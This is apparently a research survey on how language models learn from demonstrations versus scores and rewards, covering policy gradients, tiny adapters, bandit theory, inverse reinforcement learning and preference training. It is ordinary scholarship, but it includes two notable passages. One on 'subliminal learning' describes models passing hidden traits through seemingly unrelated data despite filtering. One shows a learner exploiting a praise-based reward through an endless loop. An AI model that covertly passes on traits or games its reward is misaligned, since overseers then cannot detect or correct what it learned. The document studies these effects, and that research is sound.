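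The share of information irrelevant to the task grows with the length of the solution. A 300-token solution at 1 bit per token carries 300 bits. Only 1 of those bits is relevant to the task if the learner already solves the problem half the time, and about 10 are relevant if it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts.

This measure covers one question at a time, so it understates what a good demonstration can teach. The learner's own correct answers may come from lucky guesses or clumsy methods, while the teacher's solution may use a method that works on many other problems. Some of the remaining 290 bits would then help with those problems, but the learner cannot tell them from the bits that record the teacher's punctuation.

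### How resampling removes irrelevant features

Suppose that $f(y)$ is 1 if an answer begins with "Let's" and 0 otherwise, and that one parameter does nothing except make such answers more or less likely. The two methods from the opening section then push that parameter by these average amounts:

$$\text{cloning:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f]\qquad\qquad \text{policy gradient:}\;\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(R,f)$$

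If the teacher begins 90% of answers with "Let's" and the learner begins 30% that way, cloning pushes the learner toward "Let's" by +0.60 and continues until the two rates match. The policy gradient depends on the covariance between opening with "Let's" and the score, which is zero if the opening word has no bearing on success.

The push on an irrelevant feature's parameter averages zero, but any single attempt moves the parameter up or down at random. At a pass rate of 40%, this random push has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which falls to 0.022 when the learner averages over 100 attempts and to 0.0022 over 10,000. The learner can therefore use scores to separate relevant from irrelevant features, but it needs many attempts to do so.

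The policy gradient also reinforces features that covary with reward without causing it. If the learner's more careful answers tend to open with "Let's", it will reinforce the opening along with the care.

### Training 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to predict that reinforcement learning should work with far fewer trainable parameters than imitation. A learner that imitates has to store the incidental detail along with the useful structure, while a learner that gets scores can store the useful structure alone.

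Ordinary low-rank adapters need millions of parameters, so they devised a smaller one, TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest directions in each of the model's weight matrices, remixes them with fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix $W$, the $P_i$ are random and never change, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Every layer can share the same $v_i$, so the number of trained parameters can fall to one.

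They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems, by GRPO and by supervised fine-tuning.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The reinforcement-learning run trained thirteen parameters, which occupy 208 bits at 16 bits each. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 scores, so whatever it learned from them fitted into a tiny fraction of the information they could have carried. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

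Several things besides the signal could have produced the gap. The model had not written the solutions used for fine-tuning, so, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison changes the source of the outputs as well as the content of the signal. Similar problems may also have appeared in the Qwen models' pretraining data. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance.

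The untrained model's score is also uncertain. In a separate table, which takes its untrained scores from another group's evaluation, the same Qwen model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15. The two untrained scores differ by 12 points, which suggests that much of what the small adapter learned in the main experiment was how to present an answer. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. If so, style was part of the task-relevant information, because it affected the score.

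With so few parameters, training may not need a policy gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained a similar adapter in ten models, both with GRPO and with a search that used only the number of problems each candidate adapter solved. With four or fewer trained parameters, the search matched or exceeded GRPO's gains. Averaged over the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers, while GRPO used 101,000. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so at this scale the search needed at most about 2,000 bits to match GRPO's result.

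### From small updates to guaranteed accuracy

A small update has a further use, because it limits how much a model can have memorised. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to prove minimum accuracies on new problems. For pass-fail scores, their theorem gives the following guarantee with probability at least $1-\delta$:

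$$\text{true accuracy}\;\ge\;\text{training accuracy}-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $C$ is the size of the compressed update in bits, $m$ is the number of training problems, and $n$ is the number of answers sampled per problem. The reasoning is that $C$ bits can describe at most $2^C$ different updates. If $m$ is large enough, it is very unlikely that any of so few updates does well on the training problems by luck.

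The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the update. With 456,285 problems, 64 answers to each and $\delta=0.05$, an update of 5,000 bits loosens it by about 7 percentage points. An adapter of 3 million parameters at 2 bits each would loosen it by 240 points, which leaves no guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues applied the theorem to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the untrained model's measured accuracy by 9–51% and came within 6–11% of the trained model's accuracy. The guarantee holds only for new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems.

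These results show that a small adapter can hold the improvement from reinforcement learning, but not that training on scores is the best way to put it there. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then transferred its skill to a TinyLoRA adapter by on-policy distillation, which scores every token. When they instead trained the small adapter directly on scores, the guarantee was 15% lower on average.

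This counts against part of Morris and colleagues' explanation. If a target for every token overloads a tiny adapter, distillation should have failed as supervised fine-tuning did, but it outperformed training on scores. A likely reason is that the distilled model was learning from a retrained version of itself, on its own outputs, so the two already agreed about most incidental choices and few of the bits concerned style. Supervised fine-tuning on the GSM8K demonstrations may have failed because they were so different from the model's own writing, not because they contained too many targets.

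### The signal-to-noise argument

Policy gradients often take a language model from occasional to reliable success at a task within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and clear gains can appear within ten. This is surprising because, judged by the bit count, they should be far slower than next-token training. A broader argument uses the ratio of signal to noise to explain how so few bits can have this effect.

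The argument then rules out the outputs as the cause. Cloning a model's own successful attempts uses the same outputs and adds a target for every token, so by bit count it should easily do better. According to the argument, it does worse in practice.

Most of the information in next-token training concerns words that hardly affect whether the task succeeds, and the updates that result are noise as far as the task is concerned. A score contains very little information, but all of it concerns success.

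Noise limits how fine a distinction training can learn. Late in pretraining, random differences between updates outweigh small consistent improvements. When developers lower the learning rate, more updates are averaged for each unit of change in the weights, and the loss drops quickly. Scores would have a similar effect, concentrated on one kind of task. On this account, reinforcement learning makes a small, precise change to a model that can already nearly do the task. It couldn't teach a language from scratch, and its gains should stay close to the tasks that developers reward.

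The conclusion fits the evidence on small updates well, but some of the steps towards it are weaker than others. The quick gains are as much evidence about the starting model as about the scores, since on-policy distillation also produces quick gains from a strong starting model. The score itself is all signal, but the update also contains noise, because a policy gradient pushes every token in an episode in the same direction, including the thousands that had no effect on the outcome. This noise comes from the learner's random choices rather than the teacher's habits, and only many attempts can average it out.

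### Cloning one's own successes

The claim that self-cloning does worse isolates the effect of the objective, so it needs the most careful checking. The algebra in the prime-number example already counts against a simple version of this claim. On any one question, self-cloning with fresh attempts pushes, on average, in the same direction as the policy gradient, so next-token noise can't explain a difference between their average updates.

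Self-cloning and a policy gradient with a baseline do differ in random variation. Self-cloning trains only on successes, while the policy gradient also uses failures. If an irrelevant feature appears equally in both, the policy gradient's updates to it largely cancel. When both methods take steps of the same average size, the variance of the update to such a feature is $1/(1-p)$ times as large under self-cloning, where $p$ is the pass rate. That is 1.1 times at a pass rate of 10% and 10 times at 90%. Self-cloning should therefore keep up early in training and fall behind as the model improves.

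Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing new attempts at every iteration. Their best self-cloning method, RAFT++, kept only correct answers and corrected for the samples becoming slightly out of date as the model changed within an iteration.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
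|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Self-cloning (RAFT) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Self-cloning with corrections (RAFT++) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain policy gradient (Reinforce) | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO, an older and more complex policy-gradient method | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Averaged over three benchmarks, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and finished less than a point behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety, since a model trained only on its successes soon stops generating other approaches. They also found that GRPO's main advantage over the plain policy gradient came from ignoring questions on which every attempt failed.

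Chaudhry (2026) found a larger gap in *Is it RL or Data?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 100 problems about filtering and counting whole numbers. For self-cloning, he sampled all 192 attempts per problem from the untrained model, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO used the same total of 19,200 attempts but sampled them from the current model throughout training. Accuracy on new problems of mixed difficulty was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after self-cloning and 78.8% after GRPO. The gap was similar on two other selections of problems, even though Chaudhry tuned the settings only for self-cloning.

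Staleness explains some of this. On one selection, sampling afresh three times during self-cloning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the methods. The mixture of problems probably explains more. Self-cloning keeps whatever succeeds, so its training set was filled with easy problems, and only 595 of its 7,961 examples came from hard ones. GRPO made most of its gains on the hard problems. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of examples per problem might have narrowed the gap, and he didn't test self-cloning with new samples at every step. His results come from one artificial task with three runs per condition, and re-evaluating a model on a different computer could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

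The claim that self-cloning does worse therefore holds when a model generates its samples once and reuses them, but barely holds when it keeps replacing them. Both versions train on every token, which weakens the case that next-token noise is the cause.

Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a random score, which carries no information about the task and has zero covariance with any feature on average. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run, but it suggests that noise in policy-gradient updates can substantially reduce accuracy when there is no signal to outweigh it. A score that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, while accuracy when the model always chose its most probable next token fell slightly, to 63.7%. A large apparent gain can therefore come from learning to state an answer clearly.

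### Scores that a learner sees but hardly uses

A policy gradient has to use the score because the score multiplies the update, but a language model can ignore a score it only reads in its prompt. Developers of software agents often leave the model's weights unchanged and instead show it its earlier attempts with their scores, hoping it will repeat what worked.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores contribute to the improvement. They gave models two sets of programming tasks and a text-based science simulation, and compared true scores with reversed scores, random scores and no scores. Models that saw their earlier attempts did better than models that started afresh each time, by nearly the same amount in all four conditions.

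In a further test, every condition used the same five earlier attempts and only the scores differed. Of 360 task-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement. In another 133, the model improved but did no better with true scores than with random or reversed ones. True scores beat both alternatives in only 14 pairs, though this may be an underestimate because ties counted against true scores.

The models responded to the scores, but they mainly imitated the attempts. Including a low-scoring attempt in the prompt made the model more likely to write it again, and attaching or reversing its score changed the size of this effect by at most about 14%. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the share of outputs that copied one of them from 30.5% to about 27%. With no attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of outputs happened to match one. The imitation was also fairly superficial. Shuffling the lines of the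 earlier programs lowered the average score on one set only from 0.245 to 0.243, while showing attempts at a different task lowered it to 0.122.

Kwon and colleagues tested models ranging from 4 billion parameters to mid-sized commercial systems, but none above 100 billion parameters and none trained specifically to use scores in this way. In the models they tested, the task-relevant information in a score helped little without a learning rule that acted on it.

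### What unrelated numbers can teach

Behaviour can also carry information that nobody put there on purpose. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the sequences acquired the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a safeguard that filtered the sequences by format removed 23–38% of the number data, and that program code and written reasoning also transmitted traits.

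The effect depends on a condition, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates: the teacher and the student must share a base model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why. Suppose both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training has moved it a small distance to $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$. Let $J$ describe how a model's outputs on the training prompts change with its parameters, whatever those prompts are about. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon Jd$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top Jd$, and

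$$d\cdot J^\top Jd=\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the change the teacher underwent. It brings the student closer to the teacher in general, even on subjects absent from the training data. If the two models began from different parameters, the difference in their outputs would mostly reflect their different origins, and the guarantee would no longer apply. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) recounts a small demonstration in which a student learned to recognise handwritten digits with accuracy well above chance without ever seeing a digit label.

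*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that neighbouring traits can transfer too, using teachers that each preferred one of 30 colours. A shared base model may also matter less than it first seemed, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a report that a trait transferred through ordinary prose between models with different architectures. Most experiments use teachers that like something, so it is unclear whether the student acquires a preference for owls, for example, or a general readiness to mention them.

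Training on a teacher's seemingly unrelated outputs can also transfer skills. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) selected prompts for which the common ancestor of a teacher and a student gave two ordinary words almost equal probability, and recorded which word the teacher chose. Training the student on 5,664 of these one-word answers raised its score on a programming benchmark by 5.34 points over a control that broke the link between prompts and answers. Each answer carried about one bit because the two words were almost equally likely, so the student received fewer than 6,000 bits, none visibly about programming.

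A word choice that looks stylistic and irrelevant to the task can contain a trace of the teacher's skill, but only a student with much the same parameters can learn from it. A program that checks answers transmits no such traces, good or bad, because its output depends only on whether the answers pass.

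## What a score says that a demonstration does not, and the reverse

A demonstration identifies one good action, while a score measures how good or bad one action is, so they provide different information even when they carry the same number of useful bits.

### Four actions

Suppose a learner must choose among four actions, A, B, C and D, which are worth 1, 0.9, 0 and −10. A perfect teacher always demonstrates A. These demonstrations are enough as long as A stays available and the learner can carry it out reliably. But they don't show that B is nearly as good as A, that C is worth nothing or that D is far worse than the others.

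These gaps matter as soon as the learner makes mistakes. Suppose cloning produces a policy that picks A 95% of the time.

| Where the other 5% goes | Cloning loss | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The loss depends only on the probability of A, so it is the same in all three cases. Yet the policy that sometimes picks D is worth less than half as much as the one that sometimes picks B. The gaps also matter when circumstances change. If A becomes unavailable, a learner that has seen only demonstrations of A has no reason to prefer B to D. If one in ten attempts at A starts to result in D, A is worth −0.1 on average and the learner should switch to B.

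An imperfect teacher's demonstrations reveal more about the values of actions than a perfect teacher's do. A standard model of imperfect choice makes the probability of each action proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{value})$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks better actions. With $\beta=1$, the teacher demonstrates A 44% of the time, B 40%, C 16%, and D about once in 136,000 demonstrations. A learner that knows $\beta$ can calculate the differences in value from these frequencies, because the logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies equals $\beta$ times the difference in value. But the learner usually doesn't know $\beta$, and a careless teacher facing large differences behaves just like a careful teacher facing small ones. The worst actions are also the rarest, so measuring how bad D is would take hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. A single score for D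 is enough to show this, but if the score comes from trying D in the real world, the learner incurs the loss of 10.

A single score has the opposite weakness, as Barto noted. A learner that tries B and receives 0.9 doesn't know whether another action would score higher, whereas a competent teacher's demonstration of A implies that no alternative is better. An evaluator that scores all four actions shows both which is best and how far apart they are. The structure claim, that evaluation carries a richer kind of information, is therefore true when the learner can have every option scored, but false for a single score.

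### The price of seeing one score at a time

Bandit theory, the mathematics of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, measures this price. A learner chooses one of $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds. Its *regret* is the total by which its score falls short of what the best single action would have earned. If the scores lie in a fixed range, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee in the worst case grows, up to constant factors, as

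$$\sqrt{T\log K}\;\;\text{if it sees all } K \text{ scores each round},\qquad \sqrt{KT}\;\;\text{if it sees only its own.}$$

To bring the average regret per round down to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $(\log K)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if it sees every action's score, and about $K/\varepsilon^2$ if it sees only the score of the action it chose. The second number is about 3 times the first for four actions and about 8,700 times the first for 100,000 actions. The gap arises because a learner that sees every score improves its estimate of every action in every round, while one that sees a single score has to try actions that may be bad and divide its rounds among all of them. The $\log K$ appears because a mediocre action is more likely to look best by luck when there are more actions.

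A learner that sees all $K$ scores each round needs fewer rounds than one that sees a single score, but it uses slightly more scores in total, about $K(\log K)/\varepsilon^2$. The saving is large when the evaluator is a program that takes little compute, and disappears when a person has to spend time on each score. In the four-action example, a demonstration works better than either kind of scoring, because a learner with a perfect teacher and an unchanging situation can copy A from the start and have no regret.

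Chess allows a direct comparison, because an engine can score every legal move in a position or just name the best one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained networks of the same design on positions from 10 million online games, all labelled by the engine Stockfish. One network learned the value of each legal move, meaning Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after it. Another learned the value of each position, and a third learned to copy Stockfish's best move. The network trained on move values played best, but it also had nearly 30 times as many labels, because the same games yielded about 15 billion move values and only about 530 million positions. When all three networks trained on equal numbers of examples, most of the difference disappeared.

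Per label, a move's value was therefore about as useful for training as the name of the best move. The advantage of values came from having a label for every legal move. An engine that finds the best move by evaluating all the legal ones also produces values for the rest, and recording only the best move's name discards them. A human teacher seldom evaluates 30 moves explicitly, so evaluations of the other moves may not exist in a form that anyone could record.

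### From rewards to behaviour and back

Anyone who knows the reward function and how the environment responds to each action can in principle work out the best behaviour, though the calculation may be impossible in practice. For example, the rules of chess determine perfect play, but nobody can compute it.

Inferring the reward from behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, has no unique answer even with unlimited computing power. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal and so fits any set of demonstrations. In the four-action example, any values that rank A highest fit the demonstrations, including both the true values (1, 0.9, 0, −10) and (1, −10, 0, 0.9). If A becomes unavailable, a learner that has settled on the second set will choose D, whose true value is −10.

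In tasks with many steps, there is a further source of ambiguity. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$, and add the change in that number to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the first and last values of $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, all behaviour from a given start gains or loses the same total. The best behaviour is therefore the same under $r$ and $r'$, and no demonstration of it can distinguish them. Adding such terms is called *potential-based shaping*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible given various kinds of data, and which uses of the reward are harmed by the ambiguity.

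The ambiguity becomes a problem when the setting changes, but does no harm if the learner only needs to reproduce the behaviour in the same setting, which is all that cloning attempts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a simulated example in which a robot arm must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The example starts with weights for the three goals that produced good movements in two training scenes. Many other weights produced the same movements there but very different ones in two new scenes, some of them too close to the person. One corrected movement and one comparison between two movements ruled out enough of these weights that all the rest produced the right movements in all four scenes.

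A finite list of scores does not determine the reward of unscored outputs either, but a learner with an evaluator can submit those outputs for scoring.

### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Some recent work nevertheless extracts a reward from demonstrations and improves a model by training on it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning on text is equivalent to a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. Under their assumptions, the log-probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each token equals a reward plus a shaping term:

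$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $V$ plays the role of $\Phi$. Recovering a reward this way is consistent with the ambiguity, because the method picks one of the many rewards that would explain the same text. To pick it, the method assumes that how often the teacher writes something reflects its value, as with the imperfect teacher above. If a teacher often uses a phrase out of habit, the recovered reward will favour that phrase.

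Training directly on these log-probabilities would favour short answers, because every token adds a number that is zero or negative. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, so a token receives a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, they changed the multiplier in a correct calculation of overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards hardly changed.

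They fine-tuned four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each one further on this reward using the same prompts. This improved all four on instruction-following tests. The reason isn't obvious, because under the theory's assumptions, which include a bonus for keeping the policy varied, the fine-tuned model is already the best policy for the recovered reward. The gain must therefore come from the practical changes, such as the halfway baseline or training on the model's own outputs, rather than from new information about the task.

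Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate critic to tell good reasoning from bad and use its output as the reward. Expert solutions count as good, and so do the model's own solutions if they reach the expert's final answer. The model's solutions that reach a different answer count as bad, along with expert solutions with inserted errors.

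They tested three models on school mathematics, general science and medicine, with the critic scoring every token, every fifteenth token or only the end. The method beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and subject when the best scoring option was used for each, though choosing that option after seeing the results biases the comparison in the method's favour. Scoring only the end usually worked best. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with a score only at the end, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning and 38.4% with a score on every token. After training, using the critic to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

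Fanconi and colleagues correctly describe the method as needing no external verifier, but the expert's final answer serves much the same purpose. When a problem has one right answer, a demonstration can be turned into an evaluator, because it contains the answer anyone needs to mark other attempts at that problem. This doesn't work for essays or conversations, where disagreeing with the expert is not a sign of error.

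### Feedback as a choice among options

Demonstrations, comparisons and praise can all serve as evidence about the same reward. Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, with better options more likely:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

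The function $\psi$ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. For example, it maps pressing an off switch to the robot stopping, because the reward is defined for the robot's behaviour and not for the press. A learner can start with a range of possible reward functions and use this formula to update the probability of each one after every choice.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies, if the person is reliable |
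|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The behaviour shown is at least as good as every other |
| Comparison | Two behaviours | The chosen one is at least as good as the other |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punish | Praise means the behaviour was at least as good as the person expected |
| Switching a robot off | Switch off, do nothing | Stopping is at least as good as what the robot would have done next |

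Four actions of unknown value can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. If a perfect teacher demonstrates A, only the 6 rankings with A on top remain, so the demonstration provides 2 bits of information about the ranking. A comparison between A and B leaves 12 rankings and provides 1 bit. With $K$ actions, a demonstration provides $\log_2 K$ bits, so the difference grows with the number of actions. But further demonstrations by the same teacher add nothing and leave the order of B, C and D unknown, while a comparison between B and C would provide another bit.

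Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on three unknown weights. A program chose ten queries, each time picking the demonstration or comparison that it calculated would narrow the possible rewards most. Demonstrations were the better choice at first and comparisons later. Using both led to better decisions in new grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer queries than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how the balance between demonstrations and comparisons would change with real people.

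A demonstration's advantage also depends on the learner knowing which options the teacher considered. If the teacher demonstrates B because nobody has told them about A, a learner that assumes the teacher considered all four actions will conclude that B is at least as good as A. A comparison doesn't have this problem because it includes the options being compared.

Developers often train a language model to copy demonstrations, then train it on comparisons by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, show that, for a fixed set of actions, this procedure multiplies the probabilities that the two datasets imply separately. If each dataset implies choosing A over B 80% of the time, the final policy chooses A 94% of the time, although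 neither dataset supports that figure. Fitting one reward to both datasets instead gives a weighted average of the two probabilities, which here is 80%. The stronger preference for A does no harm if A is better, but the staged procedure also magnifies errors that the two datasets share. In experiments with models of 160 million to 7 billion parameters, joint fitting outperformed the staged procedure.

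### What people mean by praise

In the table, praise depends on how an action compares with what the person expected, whereas reinforcement learning usually assumes that a score measures the value of the output. Jeon and colleagues based this entry on earlier experiments in which people rewarded and punished learners in this way. A person will praise B if they expected C and punish it if they expected A, so the same action can receive opposite scores.

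In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train simulated learners by rewarding and punishing their actions, and found that people used the feedback to communicate what they wanted the learner to do. People rewarded steps in the right direction without making sure that reaching the goal earned the highest total. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each step towards a door and 0 for each step away. A learner that maximises its total will step forwards and backwards for ever, earning 1 point every two steps. A shaping term would give −1 for the step back, so the loop would earn nothing.

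People who teach this way use scores to convey something close to a demonstration. A learner that treats praise as a hint about the intended behaviour will go to the door, while one that tries to maximise praise will find the loop. The information in a human score therefore depends on how the learner interprets it. This complication doesn't arise when a program checks whether an answer is correct.

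### Learned rewards in simulation

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. They generated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of description, one that attaches a value to a type of situation and one that compares two types. For each kind, they trained a reward model on 10,000 items and then used it to train new agents by reinforcement learning.

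Comparisons, the most common choice in practice, had no general advantage. Descriptions usually produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than the other rewards did. Yet in the humanoid walking task, a reward learned from demonstrations produced agents close to expert level. In a task with a four-legged robot, rewards that correlated well with the true reward produced agents that fell short of that level.

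In the four-action example, the estimate (0, 0.9, 1, −10) has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values because it gets D right, but it leads the learner to pick C, which is worth 0. The estimate (1, 0, 0, 0) has a correlation of only 0.38 but leads the learner to pick A, the best action. A demonstration shows which action is best, and this fact matters most for choosing but has little effect on the correlation.

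Metz and colleagues' results are little guide to how much effort real feedback would take from people. A program generated all the feedback, using the true reward and previously trained expert agents. Each kind of feedback had the same number of items, although a person can usually rate a short clip much faster than demonstrate a better one. The reward model for demonstrations also learned by contrasting them with random behaviour, so it had examples of bad behaviour that demonstrations alone would not supply.

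### Verdicts on questions the learner chooses

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves how large the gap between demonstrations and pass-fail verdicts can be. The possible outputs are points on a circle, and an unknown rule accepts the points on one half of it. The learner has a list of $M$ candidate rules, whose accepted halves differ by small rotations. A demonstration is a random point that the true rule accepts, and a verdict is that rule's pass or fail for one particular point. The learner has to reproduce the rule itself with an error of at most $1/(8M)$, which in effect requires identifying the right candidate.

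Under these conditions, the learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $M$, but only $\log_2 M$ verdicts. With 1,024 candidates and a 5% chance of failure allowed, the bounds in Sharma's proof put the number of demonstrations between about 2,400 and 7,600, compared with 10 verdicts. Two neighbouring rules disagree about only one in 2,048 of the points that either accepts, so nearly every demonstration fits both. A learner that can ask for verdicts chooses a point that half the remaining rules accept, so each verdict halves the list. Demonstrations narrow the list faster at the start. The first 100 would leave about 40 candidates on average, roughly as many as five verdicts would leave, and most of the remaining thousands are needed to separate close neighbours.

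The advantage comes from choosing which points to ask about. If the learner receives verdicts on random points, it again needs a number proportional to $M$, even though it now sees rejected points as well as accepted ones. It regains the advantage if it can choose from a large stock of unlabelled points. In the example, about 81,000 are enough for it to find the ten it wants to ask about. If it can generate the points itself, it needs only ten. The learner has no such shortcut in bandit theory, because it can't infer anything about other actions from the score of one. Here the candidate rules are related, so the learner can eliminate half of them with a well-chosen question. Sharma's result concerns simple rules in two dimensions with error-free verdicts, and he does not claim that language models represent good and bad answers in this way.

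In a companion example, two rules both accept a certain point, and the teacher always demonstrates that point. No number of demonstrations can distinguish the rules, but a single verdict on a point where they disagree can. Sharma notes that a learner that copies the teacher would still give an acceptable answer under either rule.

Demonstrations can be an efficient signal when the learner only has to do as well as the teacher. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) considers a learner that knows the class of possible rewards but receives no scores during training. If the learner can give two or more answers to each question and only the best one counts, the number of demonstrations it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's performance grows as $1/\varepsilon$, even when the teacher is imperfect. Halving the shortfall then takes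 about twice as many demonstrations, whereas in the bandit problem it takes four times as many rounds.

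## Whether a judge is easier to learn than a policy

A learner gets more from demonstrations if it already knows which rewards are possible, but developers of language models usually have to learn the reward too. Many fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the policy against it by reinforcement learning. DPO fits the policy directly to the same preferences, which is simpler, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites several comparisons in which the two-stage method gave better results.

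### Why a reward model should not help

The two-stage method's success is puzzling because of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let $r^*$ be the standard that people apply, $D$ their recorded preferences, $\hat r$ the reward model and $\hat\pi$ the final policy. Then

$$I(\hat\pi;r^*)\le I(\hat r;r^*)\le I(D;r^*)$$

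Reinforcement learning produces fresh answers, but the reward model's scores for them are guesses based on the same preferences, so they add no information about what people want. Scores from a person or a program would add new information. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences avoids a step that can only lose information.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions the extra step changes nothing. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

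$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

The two-stage method fits $r$ to the recorded choices, then finds the policy with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for variety. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The direct method replaces $r$ with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ and fits the policy to the choices in one step.

Suppose there are only two possible summaries, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. The reward model learns a reward difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and the best policy for that reward chooses A 80% of the time. The direct method sets the ratio of the two probabilities to 4 to 1, which gives the same policy.

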